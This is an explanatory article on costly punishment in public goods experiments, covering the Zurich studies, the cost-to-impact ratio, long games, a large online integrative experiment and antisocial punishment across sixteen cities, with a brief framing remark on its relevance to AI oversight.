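# Costly punishment and cooperation across cultures, and what the findings mean for the oversight of AI

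## The public goods game and costly punishment

Costly punishment means paying from one's own earnings to reduce someone else's. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists study it mostly with a laboratory exercise, the public goods game, in which each member of a small group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a pool that benefits everyone. Experiments since the 1990s have repeatedly found that many people will pay to penalise members who put in little, and that contributions then rise. Much of the early evidence came from university students in rich Western countries, and many later studies have tested whether people elsewhere behave the same way.

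The findings also bear on the oversight of AI. Developers train AI models on people's ratings, which act as rewards and penalties, and some researchers propose that AI agents, or institutions that oversee them, should punish agents that misbehave. Both approaches rest on assumptions about who punishes whom and what the punishment achieves. Researchers have used the public goods game to test such assumptions on people.

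### One round of the game

At the start of a round each of the $n$ members receives $y$ tokens, which are worth real money at the end. Member $i$ puts $g_i$ tokens into the pool and keeps the rest. Everyone decides at the same time. The experimenter then multiplies the pool and shares it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the earnings of member $i$ as

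$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na.$$

The number $a$ is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member, including the giver, receives for one token put in the pool. Because $a$ is below 1 and $na$ is above 1, each token returns less than one token to the giver but more than one to the group as a whole, which puts the giver's interest in conflict with the group's.

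Take four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. A token in the pool returns 0.4 to the person who gave it, so she is down 0.6, but it pays out 1.6 across the group. Three possible rounds look like this:

| What the players do | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps everything | 24 | 44 | 116 |
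| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

The player who keeps everything while the others give is a free rider, a member who contributes little or nothing and still receives a share of the pool. He earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 he would have earned by joining in. Keeping everything earns him 12 tokens more whatever the other three do, so a player who cares only about his own money should always do it. If all four reason this way, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32.

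Real players start out more generous than that and then drift towards it. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments without punishment, in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation, meaning that many people contribute more when others do, or when they expect others to. In the basic game, a conditional cooperator who finds a free rider in the group can respond only by giving less herself. That hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, and they cut back in turn.

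### Adding punishment

In a second stage, members see what each of the others contributed, without names, and may spend tokens to reduce the earnings of anyone they choose. In a common version, each token spent removes three from the target. Nobody in the group receives the tokens that the punisher spends or the target loses. Researchers call this peer punishment because any member can punish any other and there is no central authority.

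In the round with one free rider, he has 44 tokens and the three contributors have 24 each. Bringing him down to 32, the amount he would have earned by contributing, means removing 12 tokens, which costs 4. Suppose one contributor pays all of it. She ends the round with 20, the other two contributors keep their 24, and the group's total falls from 116 to 100. If the free rider responds by contributing everything in the next round, all four earn 32. That is 8 more than each contributor had before the punishment, although only one of them paid the 4 tokens for it.

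This is the second-order free-rider problem. The deterrent is a public good, because everyone who contributes benefits from it, and each of them would rather somebody else paid for it. The problem is worse if the group breaks up after the round, because the punisher has spent 4 tokens and the benefit goes to people she may never meet. Under the standard assumption that players are rational, care only about money and know this about one another, the punishment stage should make no difference. Nobody punishes in the last round because no rounds follow it, so nobody contributes in that round either. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

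Sigmund's review of the field, *Punish or perish?* (2007), describes the same difficulty in evolutionary terms. In a population where everyone contributes and punishes, defectors do badly. But someone who contributes and never punishes does as well as the punishers when there are no defectors, and slightly better whenever one appears, because she gives up nothing to punish him. Her type spreads until too few punishers remain to keep defectors out, and then contributions collapse. Punishing people who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level, and Sigmund reports that experiments had not found people doing it. Punishment is also hard to establish in the first place, because a few punishers in a population of defectors would have to punish nearly everyone they met, at a ruinous loss to themselves and with little effect on the defectors.

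### The Zurich experiments

So theory gives two reasons to expect little punishment. Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction at the University of Zurich in January and February 1996, on 112 students from many fields other than economics. They used groups of four, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, as in the example above. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. In the Partner treatment, 40 students stayed in the same group throughout. In the Stranger treatment, the other 72 played in sessions of 24 and were randomly regrouped every round. Even in the fixed groups nobody could build a reputation, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a random order.

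Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's first-stage earnings, and points became more expensive as they added up. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30, so the ratio of cost to loss was not a fixed one to three. Against a free rider who had earned 44 tokens, each point removed 4.4 tokens, but the first cost 1 token and the tenth cost a further 5.

Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, came out as follows:

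| Treatment | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger (new groups each round) | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partner (fixed groups) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round of the fixed groups with punishment, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything they had, whereas 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing when there was no punishment. After ten rounds of declining contributions, players gave more as soon as punishment was allowed, before anyone had been punished, so the threat of punishment explains part of the increase.

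Punishment went mostly to players who gave less than the rest of their group, and the further a player fell below the average of the other three, the more points he received. In fixed groups, players who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 points on average and lost roughly two thirds of their earnings for the round. Players in fixed groups who were punished for giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round after 89 per cent of the sanctions, by 4.6 tokens on average; in the reshuffled groups the figures were 78 per cent and 3.8 tokens. Players who gave more than average also received a few points, which Fehr and Gächter attributed to mistakes, spite and misdirected revenge. This antisocial punishment looked minor in Zurich but turned out to be common in some other cities.

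Punishment could still have been an investment, since a punisher would benefit from a free rider's later contributions if they played together again. That was certain in fixed groups, and there was a small chance of it even in the reshuffled groups. The longer working paper that preceded the article, Fehr and Gächter (1999), also titled *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, describes two further sessions that ruled this out. Forty-eight people played six rounds with punishment and six without, and the experimenters guaranteed, and told them, that no one would meet the same person twice within each set of six. Contributions were slightly lower than in the ordinary Stranger treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant, though with 48 people the test could have missed a modest one. Contributions were again much higher with punishment than without, and people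 still punished in the last round, when they could not gain from changing anyone's later behaviour.

In 2002 the same two economists published a second experiment, in which the main design never put the same two players in a group twice. Players went through six rounds without punishment and six with it. The price of punishment was now simpler. A player gave up one money unit to take three from somebody else, according to a textbook figure drawn from the data, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Contributions fell from round to round without punishment and rose with it. Sigmund writes that with punishment they climb to almost 100 per cent of the endowment, even among people who will not meet again. In the 1996 sessions, only fixed groups reached that level, while contributions in reshuffled groups levelled off at around 60 per cent.

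The 2002 experiment also gave the behaviour its best-known name, altruistic punishment. Elster (2005) explains the term with an example in which A pays to punish B for defecting, and C gains because B behaves better in a later game with C. Elster calls the act altruistic "at least in its consequences", which is a sensible qualification because the punishers may not have had C in mind. In the 1999 paper, Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine running into a free rider who had given 2 francs when they and two others had given between 14 and 18. Their average anger was 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 when the others had given only 3 to 7 francs. The sample was small and the meeting was imagined, but the answers match the pattern of actual punishment, which also grew with the size of the shortfall. Anger is a plausible motive, and it would explain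 why people punish without working out who benefits.

### Strong reciprocity

Fehr, the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and several colleagues argue from results like these that many people are strong reciprocators. Strong reciprocators reward those who cooperate and punish those who break norms, at their own expense, even when they can expect nothing in return. Older theories explain cooperation by kinship, by repeated dealings between the same two people, or by the value of a good reputation. Strong reciprocity is meant to explain what these theories cannot easily explain, which is cooperation in large groups of unrelated strangers who may never meet again. Sigmund notes that its proponents, who had worked together on a large study of economic games in small-scale societies, disagree more than their reputation as a single camp suggests.

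The thesis holds even if only some people are like this. Fehr and Gächter point to a model by Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt in which some players care about fairness and others only about money. A selfish minority is enough to ruin cooperation for a fair-minded majority when players can't punish each other. If they can, even a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full cooperation, because the selfish players contribute to avoid the fine and the conditional cooperators then have no reason to hold back. On this account, the Zurich students need not have changed character between round ten and round eleven, because the new rules changed which students determined how the others behaved.

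The thesis makes two claims. The first is that people punish free riders at a cost to themselves, even in anonymous games with no future interactions. The Zurich evidence for this is strong, at least for Zurich students. The second is that humans evolved a disposition to do this because it served cooperation in groups. A laboratory game can't settle the second claim. Players may be following habits they formed among colleagues and neighbours whom they will see again, even though those habits no longer benefit them in the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter left the evolutionary question open in 1999. Sigmund has doubts about one popular answer, that groups of punishers outlived other groups in conflicts. He thinks such conflicts probably shaped courage and the readiness to die for one's group, but finds it less compelling that they shaped how people behave in economic games about fairness.

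### What "punishment works" can mean

People who say that punishment works may mean that people are willing to pay to punish free riders, that contributions rise when punishment is possible, or that the group ends up earning more. These claims are easy to confuse because the first two held so clearly in the best-known experiments, but none of them guarantees the next. If people spend their tokens punishing generous members, contributions may not rise. Higher contributions raise earnings only when the extra output of the pool is worth more than the tokens that punishers and their targets lose.

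The Zurich results on earnings were mixed. In the first round with punishment, groups earned roughly 40 per cent less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment earned more than those without it from round four onwards, and about 20 per cent more by round ten. Reshuffled groups with punishment earned more only in the last two rounds, by about 10 per cent at the end. Sigmund points out that average income in the 2002 experiment was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without. He hoped that punishment would become rare once most players cooperated, so that the threat alone would sustain cooperation at little cost.

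A much larger experiment shows that punishment can raise contributions while lowering earnings. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and the price of punishment. They measured efficiency, the group's total earnings after the costs of punishment, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. In the first wave of 320 conditions, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment, but average efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

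## When punishment raises contributions and when it raises earnings

The rules of the game are enough to explain how contributions can rise while earnings fall. In the standard version, four players have 20 tokens each and the MPCR is 0.4. In the punishment stage, each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target.

### Two thresholds

A player who keeps a token instead of contributing it gains $1-a = 0.6$. Each point he receives costs him $e = 3$ tokens. Suppose he expects the other three to give him $q$ points between them for every token he keeps. If he cares only about his expected earnings, keeping the token stops paying once

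$$qe \ge 1-a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \ge \frac{0.6}{3} = 0.2.$$

One point for every five withheld tokens is enough. A player who keeps all 20 has to expect 4 points, or the 12-token fine from the earlier example.

The group needs a separate calculation. A point destroys $1+e = 4$ tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. An extra contributed token adds $na-1 = 0.6$ to the group's total. If $k$ is the number of extra contributed tokens that a point brings about, the point pays for itself only when

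$$k \ge \frac{1+e}{na-1} = \frac{4}{0.6} \approx 6.7.$$

Punishment can easily deter free riding without raising the group's earnings. Punishing a complete free rider just enough to deter him takes 4 points and destroys 16 tokens, so the group needs about 27 extra contributed tokens to recover the loss. He can contribute at most 20 per round, so even if he contributes the full amount from the next round on, the group doesn't get ahead until the second round after the punishment. A point assigned in the last round can't lead to later contributions, so it is a pure loss to the group.

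This calculation leaves out two benefits. If everyone believes the threat of punishment, nobody has to carry it out, so it costs nothing. Without punishment, the other three would probably not have kept contributing alongside a free rider, so punishing him also preserves some of their contributions. But punishment points assigned to someone who already contributes everything can't raise her contribution, and an angry punisher may assign more points than deterrence requires.

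The punisher receives 0.4 tokens for each extra token in the pool, so a punishment point repays her if it brings in 2.5 tokens. If it brings in more than 2.5 but fewer than 6.7, she gains while the group as a whole loses, because the target bears most of the loss. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues from analysis and simulation that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from games in which punishers may expect to profit. His argument fits the fixed groups in Zurich better than the sessions in which nobody met twice.

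### The ratio of cost to impact

Raising $e$, the number of tokens a point removes, lowers the first threshold and raises the second. When a point removes 1 token, deterring a complete free rider takes 12 points, so a contributor who earned 24 tokens that round would have to spend half of them to do it alone. When a point removes 4 tokens, 3 points are enough. Each point destroys more, but the total destroyed, including the tokens spent on punishing, falls from 24 to 15 because the group needs fewer points.

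Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, tested this with 120 participants in London. Fixed groups played the standard game for ten rounds, with six groups in each version. The versions differed only in how much each punishment point reduced the punished player's earnings. The contributions and earnings below are the paper's figures per player per round, and the two ratios follow from its reported totals.

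| Tokens removed per point | Average contribution | Points per withheld token (needed to deter) | Extra tokens contributed per point (needed to break even) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | – | – | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 0.10 (0.60) | 2.7 (3.3) | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 0.13 (0.30) | 6.7 (5.0) | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 0.20 (0.20) | 13.3 (6.7) | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 0.14 (0.15) | 29.0 (8.3) | 28.1 |

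Punishment came close to the deterrence threshold only when each point removed 3 or 4 tokens, and contributions rose from round to round only in those versions. Contributions held roughly steady when a point removed 2 tokens and fell when it removed 1. They started at similar levels in all five versions, between 40 and 63 per cent of the endowment. In the last two rounds, 79 per cent of players in the version without punishment contributed nothing, while 75 per cent of those in the 4-token version contributed their whole endowment.

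The close match between the ratios and the deterrence threshold is somewhat misleading, because the ratios average over all players. People gave most of their punishment points to players who contributed less than the rest of their group. The punishment for withholding a token therefore depends on how much the others contribute, and it may be close to zero in a group that contributes little.

Participants bought fewer punishment points when each point was more powerful, 102 in the strongest version against 300 in the weakest. Total damage still rose with the power of the points, up to a cost-to-damage ratio of one to three. With the weakest punishment, participants bought far fewer than the 0.6 points per withheld token needed for deterrence, and the gains from the points they did buy didn't cover the cost.

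In the published version, Nikiforakis and Normann (2007) conclude that punishment lowers earnings when it is too weak to stop contributions from declining, but there is little evidence that it lowers them. With only six groups in each condition, players with the weakest punishment earned half a token less per round than players without punishment, and in the second half of the game they earned slightly more. The earnings gains at ratios of one to three and one to four are much larger and statistically significant.

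Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied both the price and the impact of a punishment point, and recruited well beyond the usual student population. Their working paper, *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, states the result more bluntly, saying that cooperation breaks down when punishment is relatively expensive or has little impact. The evidence that the ratio of impact to price matters therefore doesn't come only from a sample of London students.

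### Short and long games

In the London groups, the effect of punishment on earnings also depended on the number of rounds. In the first round, punishment reduced earnings and had not yet raised contributions. Cumulative earnings overtook those of the groups without punishment in round four when each punishment point removed 4 tokens, in round seven when it removed 3, and only in the last two rounds when it removed 2. When it removed 1, they never did. An experimenter who had stopped after five rounds would have reported that punishment at the usual ratio of one to three lowers groups' earnings.

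In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested how the length of a game changes the effect of punishment. Groups of three stayed together for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Over roughly the first ten rounds of the long game, punishment cost groups more than the extra cooperation was worth. After that the gains exceeded the costs, because contributions stayed high and people rarely needed to punish. The magazine Reason quotes the economists' conclusion that the costs of punishment "become negligible" in the long run. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that average earnings dropped steeply in the fiftieth round, when players tried to get away with contributing less or punished with impunity. Punishment in that round couldn't recover its cost, since no contributions would follow.

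Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012, *In the long-run we are all dead*) repeated the comparison over 30 rounds of the standard four-player game at the University of Melbourne. In the first 15 rounds, players earned 23.5 tokens per round without punishment and 23.6 with it. In the last 15, they earned 22.7 without it and 27.7 with it. In the game with punishment, contributions rose from 12.3 to 14.8 tokens between the two halves, but most of the increase in earnings came from a fall in punishment. If nobody had punished, contributions of 12.3 tokens would have given each player 27.4 tokens per round, so punishment used up 3.8 tokens per player per round in the first half. In the second half it used up 1.2. Averaged over all 30 rounds, players earned 2.5 tokens more per round with punishment, but with ten groups in each version, the difference was not statistically significant.

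In both experiments, players who received punishment points couldn't tell who had sent them and couldn't punish back in the same round. Engelmann and Nikiforakis added a version without these protections. Players kept the same identification number throughout, everyone saw who had punished whom, and new punishment stages followed until nobody punished. Contributions were about as high as with ordinary punishment, but some players got into feuds. Spending on punishment showed no sign of falling over time. Earnings were not significantly higher than in groups that couldn't punish, even in the later rounds.

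This seriously limits the long-run result. People who deal with each other for years usually know who has punished them, so the long relationships that give punishment time to raise earnings also give its targets time to retaliate. Ten groups per version are too few to conclude that retaliation eliminates the gain entirely, but enough to doubt that time alone secures it.

Long games can also turn out badly when losses carry over from one round to the next. In the games described so far, everyone receives 20 new tokens each round, regardless of earlier results. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) ran a 20-round game in which, broadly, a player's earnings in one round became her endowment in the next, and found that only a few groups achieved lasting cooperation. Under such rules, destroying a token in round one also removes whatever it would have earned later, so early punishment is much more expensive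 than the calculation of 6.7 tokens suggests.

### Fourteen features at once

Each of these experiments varied one or two features and held the rest fixed. They can show that a feature matters, but they leave open how much it matters compared with the others and whether its effect depends on them. The online experiment by Alsobay, Rand, Watts and Almaatouq addresses both problems. In the preprint, Alsobay and colleagues treat every version of the game as a combination of 14 settings. Groups had from 2 to 20 players and played from 1 to 30 rounds, with an MPCR between 0.06 and 0.7. Punishing cost between 1 and 4 coins per unit, and each coin spent removed between 1 and 4. The researchers also varied

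- whether players could chat, whether they knew how many rounds remained, whether they saw one another's earnings, and whether they learned who had punished or rewarded whom;
- whether contributions could be any amount or had to be all or nothing, and whether the endowment started in the player's pocket or in the pool;
- whether players could reward each other, and how much a reward was worth.

The last of the 14 was whether the game allowed punishment. For each combination of the other 13, the researchers planned one game with punishment and one without, and compared the two. The first wave covered 320 conditions, usually with one game in each, to spread the sample as widely as possible. The second covered 40 new conditions, chosen at random and registered in advance, with 8 to 12 games in each. Together, the two waves produced 147,618 decisions.

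Contributions rose from 73 to 80 per cent in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. Average efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave, but only from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, and the second fall just missed the conventional level of statistical significance. So the evidence that punishment raises contributions is firmer than the evidence that it lowers average earnings.

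The average effect of punishment matters less than how widely the effect varies. In the first wave, the researchers sorted the conditions into 20 clusters of similar games. Punishment raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80 (43 per cent) in the best cluster and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 (44 per cent) in the worst. In the second wave, the best result was a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 (29 per cent) and the worst was a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 (44 per cent). The final version in *Science*, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), gives the range as 43 per cent improvement to 44 per cent reduction.

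Those extremes probably overstate the true range, because they are the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates, and chance pushes the highest up and the lowest down. The worst cluster in the first wave had an estimated effect of −0.34 with a standard error of 0.22, which on its own is compatible with no effect. The researchers estimate that real differences between games account for a little over a third of the variation in the measured effects, and sampling error for the rest. Still, chance alone would not easily produce this much variation. The fall to 0.40 in the second wave is based on repeated games.

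### Predicting when punishment helps

To find out which features mattered, the researchers trained statistical models on the first wave. They then used the models to predict how efficient groups with punishment would be in the second wave's 20 pairs of conditions, given the rules and the efficiency of the matching groups without punishment. The best model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weight of weak predictors, with interactions between every pair of features. It accounted for 53 per cent of the variation that remained after guessing the first-wave average.

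The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics, six of whom had published on public goods games, and to 500 laypeople. The academics' averaged forecasts accounted for 2 per cent of the variation and the laypeople's for 5 per cent. None of the 553 individuals beat the model, but the best layperson nearly matched it, with an average standardised error of −0.334 against the model's −0.336 (lower is better). The least accurate of the five models did only slightly better than the constant guess. With only 20 cases to predict, the model's margin over the academics' averaged forecast is uncertain. The academics still did strikingly badly, given that many of the individual effects were already in the literature. Knowing about these effects apparently didn't help people combine them.

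To measure how much the best model relied on a feature, the researchers shuffled that feature's values across the second-wave games and recorded how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Rise in prediction error | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat between players | 60% | Higher in general |
| Endowment starts in the pool | 18% | Higher if players can contribute any amount, lower if all or nothing |
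| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only if players can chat |
| Rewards available | 4.6% | Higher in general |
| Tokens removed per token spent | About 0 | No clear effect |

The effects of making contributions all or nothing and of showing players one another's earnings depended mostly on other features of the game. Visible earnings weakened the benefit of long games with chat. Starting the endowment in the pool helped when contributions could vary and hurt when they were all or nothing, and visible earnings weakened the benefit and worsened the harm. The experiment can't identify the reasons, but the researchers suggest that players may lose the will to punish when they see free riders earning more, or may find it easier to retaliate.

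Communication ranked first in all five models, but the order of the other features varied. Chat plausibly lets a group agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, which would prevent wasted points and gaps in enforcement. In one game, 15 players used chat to agree to spend all their coins rewarding each other every round. They reached an efficiency of 27, where full cooperation counts as 1, and the researchers excluded the game as an outlier.

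### Conflicts with the earlier experiments

Two of these results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. In London, the number of tokens a point removed determined whether cooperation declined or became nearly full, yet it had almost no predictive value online. Groups in the 50-round experiment benefited from a long game even though, as far as the published descriptions show, nobody could chat.

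Part of the explanation may be that the groups started at different levels of contribution. Without punishment, the London students contributed 23 per cent of their endowment on average, and the online participants 73 per cent. Stronger punishment therefore had much less room to raise contributions online. A rise from 73 to 80 per cent of 20 tokens is 1.4 tokens per player. In the standard game, each player's extra 1.4 tokens would add about 0.8 tokens to the group's earnings, and roughly one punishment point for every five players in each round would cancel the gain. When contributions are already high, avoiding needless punishment matters more than making each point powerful enough to deter. Chat could help people avoid needless punishment, while the ratio could only help with deterrence.

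Alsobay and colleagues offer another possibility, that their model picked up chance patterns involving the ratio in the first wave. A test on 20 pairs of conditions, with all the other features varying too, could also miss an effect that a controlled comparison finds easily. The London result is the better evidence of what the ratio does in small fixed groups without chat, but the online result gives more reason to think the ratio is a poor guide when someone knows little else about how a group works.

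The efficiency scale also makes some losses look larger, because it compares a group's earnings with the most that cooperation could add. In the standard game that is 12 tokens per player, so destroying 4 tokens per player lowers the score by a third. If the experimenter multiplies the pool by only 1.2, cooperation can add just 4 tokens per player, and the same loss lowers the score by a full point. Punishment therefore looks worst in games where cooperation could add little. This is fair as a measure of waste, but those games can dominate an average over many different games.

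In MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Almaatouq cautions that such games differ greatly from real settings like vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in their own setting instead of relying on the study's results.

### When rules look like culture

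The experiment varied the game and kept the population much the same. The researchers recruited 604 people from a panel of attentive workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 6,496 from Prolific, both online platforms where people take part in studies for pay. The Prolific participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and said they were fluent in English. The results show how much outcomes can change when the society stays much the same, but they can't show whether chat would matter as much in another society, or whether people there would punish the same players.

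That makes it risky to compare studies from different countries. Suppose a laboratory in one country lets students remove 3 tokens per point and reports average contributions of 16 tokens, while a laboratory in another country lets them remove only 1 and reports an average of 8. The London experiment produced almost exactly those two averages with participants from a single city, so the gap wouldn't show that people in the first country enforce cooperation better. Differences in the length of the game can also make comparisons misleading. In the Melbourne groups, punishment would have appeared to leave earnings unchanged if the experiment had ended after 15 rounds, and to raise them if someone had looked only at the next 15.

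The problem is worse because research groups tend to reuse their own software, instructions and prices, so the rules of the experiments vary with location. When each place has only one or two studies, no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effects of rules and location. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have the same difficulty and are also affected by unrecorded differences in procedure. Alsobay and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that an experiment's design may affect results more than the population does.

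Researchers can separate the effects of the society from those of the game's rules by using the same rules everywhere, as Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) did with 16 comparable participant pools in *Antisocial punishment across societies*. But this compares the societies under only one set of rules. Two populations that differ sharply when they punish anonymously and without talking might behave much more alike if they could talk first, or differ more if they could see who had punished them. Testing this would take an experiment that varied both the rules and the society, a combination that Alsobay and colleagues describe as largely unexplored.

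## Antisocial punishment and the sixteen-city experiment

Fehr and Gächter's students in Zurich occasionally punished someone who had contributed more than average. This seemed minor until Herrmann and colleagues ran the game under identical rules with students in sixteen cities and found that it was the main difference in punishment between cities. Students punished free riders about equally hard almost everywhere, but in some cities they also punished people who contributed. Where they did this most, contributions rose little or not at all.

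The game was the standard one, with four players and punishment points that each cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. A player could give each of the others up to 10 points, and players never learned who had punished them. Each group stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. All 1,120 participants were undergraduates of similar age and middle-class background, and most didn't know each other. This makes it hard to attribute differences between the cities to age or class, but it also means that the students of one city usually stand in for a whole country.

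### Whom the students punished

Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher, regardless of the group's average. A player who gave 5 tokens and punishes one who gave 12 is punishing antisocially, even if the other two members each gave 20. Punishment between two players who both gave 5 also counts, although the punisher may have wanted everyone to give more. Herrmann and colleagues think some antisocial punishment was meant to raise contributions, because in most cities players who had given more received less of it.

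In Boston, students spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they did, and 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had given 11 to 20 less. These averages include students who spent nothing. The differences between cities in how much students punished free riders narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), after adjustment for the size of the shortfall, the round and the students' backgrounds.

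The same analysis found large and highly significant differences in antisocial punishment between cities. Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham had the least, and Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most. In some cities, students punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as they punished free riders. Part of this was probably revenge, since students who had been punished more in one round generally gave out more antisocial punishment in the next.

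### How it cancels the deterrent

A player who gives nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 12. The deterrence threshold in the previous section assumed that he could avoid punishment by contributing. If contributors get punished too, what matters is how many more points he receives for giving nothing. Let $p_0$ be the number of points he expects if he gives nothing and $p_{20}$ the number he expects if he gives everything. Each point costs him 3 tokens, so punishment deters him only if

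$$3\,(p_0 - p_{20}) > 12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_0 - p_{20} > 4.$$

Suppose the other three players contribute everything and give a free rider 6 punishment points between them. He earns 44 tokens, loses 18 and ends up with 26. If he had contributed everything without being punished, he would have ended up with 32, so he does better to contribute. But if the others would also have given him 3 points for contributing, he would have lost 9 of those 32 tokens and ended up with 23, so he does better to give nothing. The free rider receives 6 points in both cases, so someone who measured only the punishment of free riders would expect the two groups to behave alike.

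Punishing everybody more harshly doesn't restore the deterrent. If giving nothing draws 10 points of punishment and giving everything draws 7, the difference is still 3 points, so free riding is still more profitable.

Antisocial punishment can also cancel out everything the group gains from cooperating. If all four players contribute everything and each still receives 3 punishment points, the punishers spend 12 tokens and the targets lose 36. The group is left with 80 of its 128 tokens, the same as if nobody had contributed or punished.

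In Boston, where contributors are mostly safe from punishment, the deterrent to free riding is strong. Three students who each spend the average 2.74 tokens on punishing a free rider give him about 8 points in total, twice the difference that deterrence requires.

### Contributions in the sixteen cities

The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment. The contributions are averages over all ten rounds, out of 20 tokens, as Herrmann and colleagues report them.

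| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
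| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

In the eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, contributions rose by at least 5.3 tokens. Among the other eight, only Seoul had a comparable rise. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the game with punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

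The change in contributions was at least weakly significant in eleven cities and not significant in five. Judging by the averages, four of the five were probably Riyadh, Athens, Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk, and the fifth was Istanbul, Samara or Minsk. In earlier comparable experiments with fixed groups in the United States and Western Europe, punishment had always raised contributions.

Differences in general generosity don't explain the pattern. Students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne when punishment was unavailable, but over 4 tokens less when it was available. The gap between the cities with the highest and lowest contributions nearly doubled, from 6.6 tokens without punishment to 12.3 with it.

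Averages over ten rounds may slightly understate the benefit of punishment in the cities at the bottom of the table. Without punishment, contributions declined almost everywhere, as they usually do. With punishment, they held steady or rose in every city, though sometimes at a very low level. A longer game might therefore have shown some benefit even in Athens, though punishment would have kept reducing the students' earnings every round.

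Earnings differed between cities by far more than contributions can explain. Herrmann and colleagues put the gap in average earnings between the highest-earning and lowest-earning cities at more than 250 percentage points. Before punishment is deducted, the Boston average contribution of 18.0 tokens gives each player 30.8 tokens per round and the Athens average of 5.7 gives 23.4, a difference of about a third. Most of the gap must therefore come from tokens that players destroyed by punishing.

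Of the three claims about punishment, only the first, that people will pay to punish free riders, held in all sixteen cities. The claim that punishment raises contributions failed in about a third of them. The claim that it raises the group's earnings must also fail in Riyadh, Athens and Muscat, because average contributions there were no higher with punishment and nothing offset its cost. That claim is doubtful in some other cities too. In Minsk, average contributions rose by 2.4 tokens, which was worth about 1.4 tokens per player per round, and one punishment point per round for every three players would have nearly cancelled that gain.

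### Does antisocial punishment cause the low contributions?

Antisocial punishment and contributions had a correlation of −0.90 across the sixteen cities, but this doesn't establish that the punishment kept contributions down. Cities where students later spent more on antisocial punishment already had lower contributions in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished. Students there may have expected antisocial punishment, or may have been less willing to cooperate in that setting for other reasons. The definition may also add to the correlation, because when everybody gives the same small amount, any punishment counts as antisocial.

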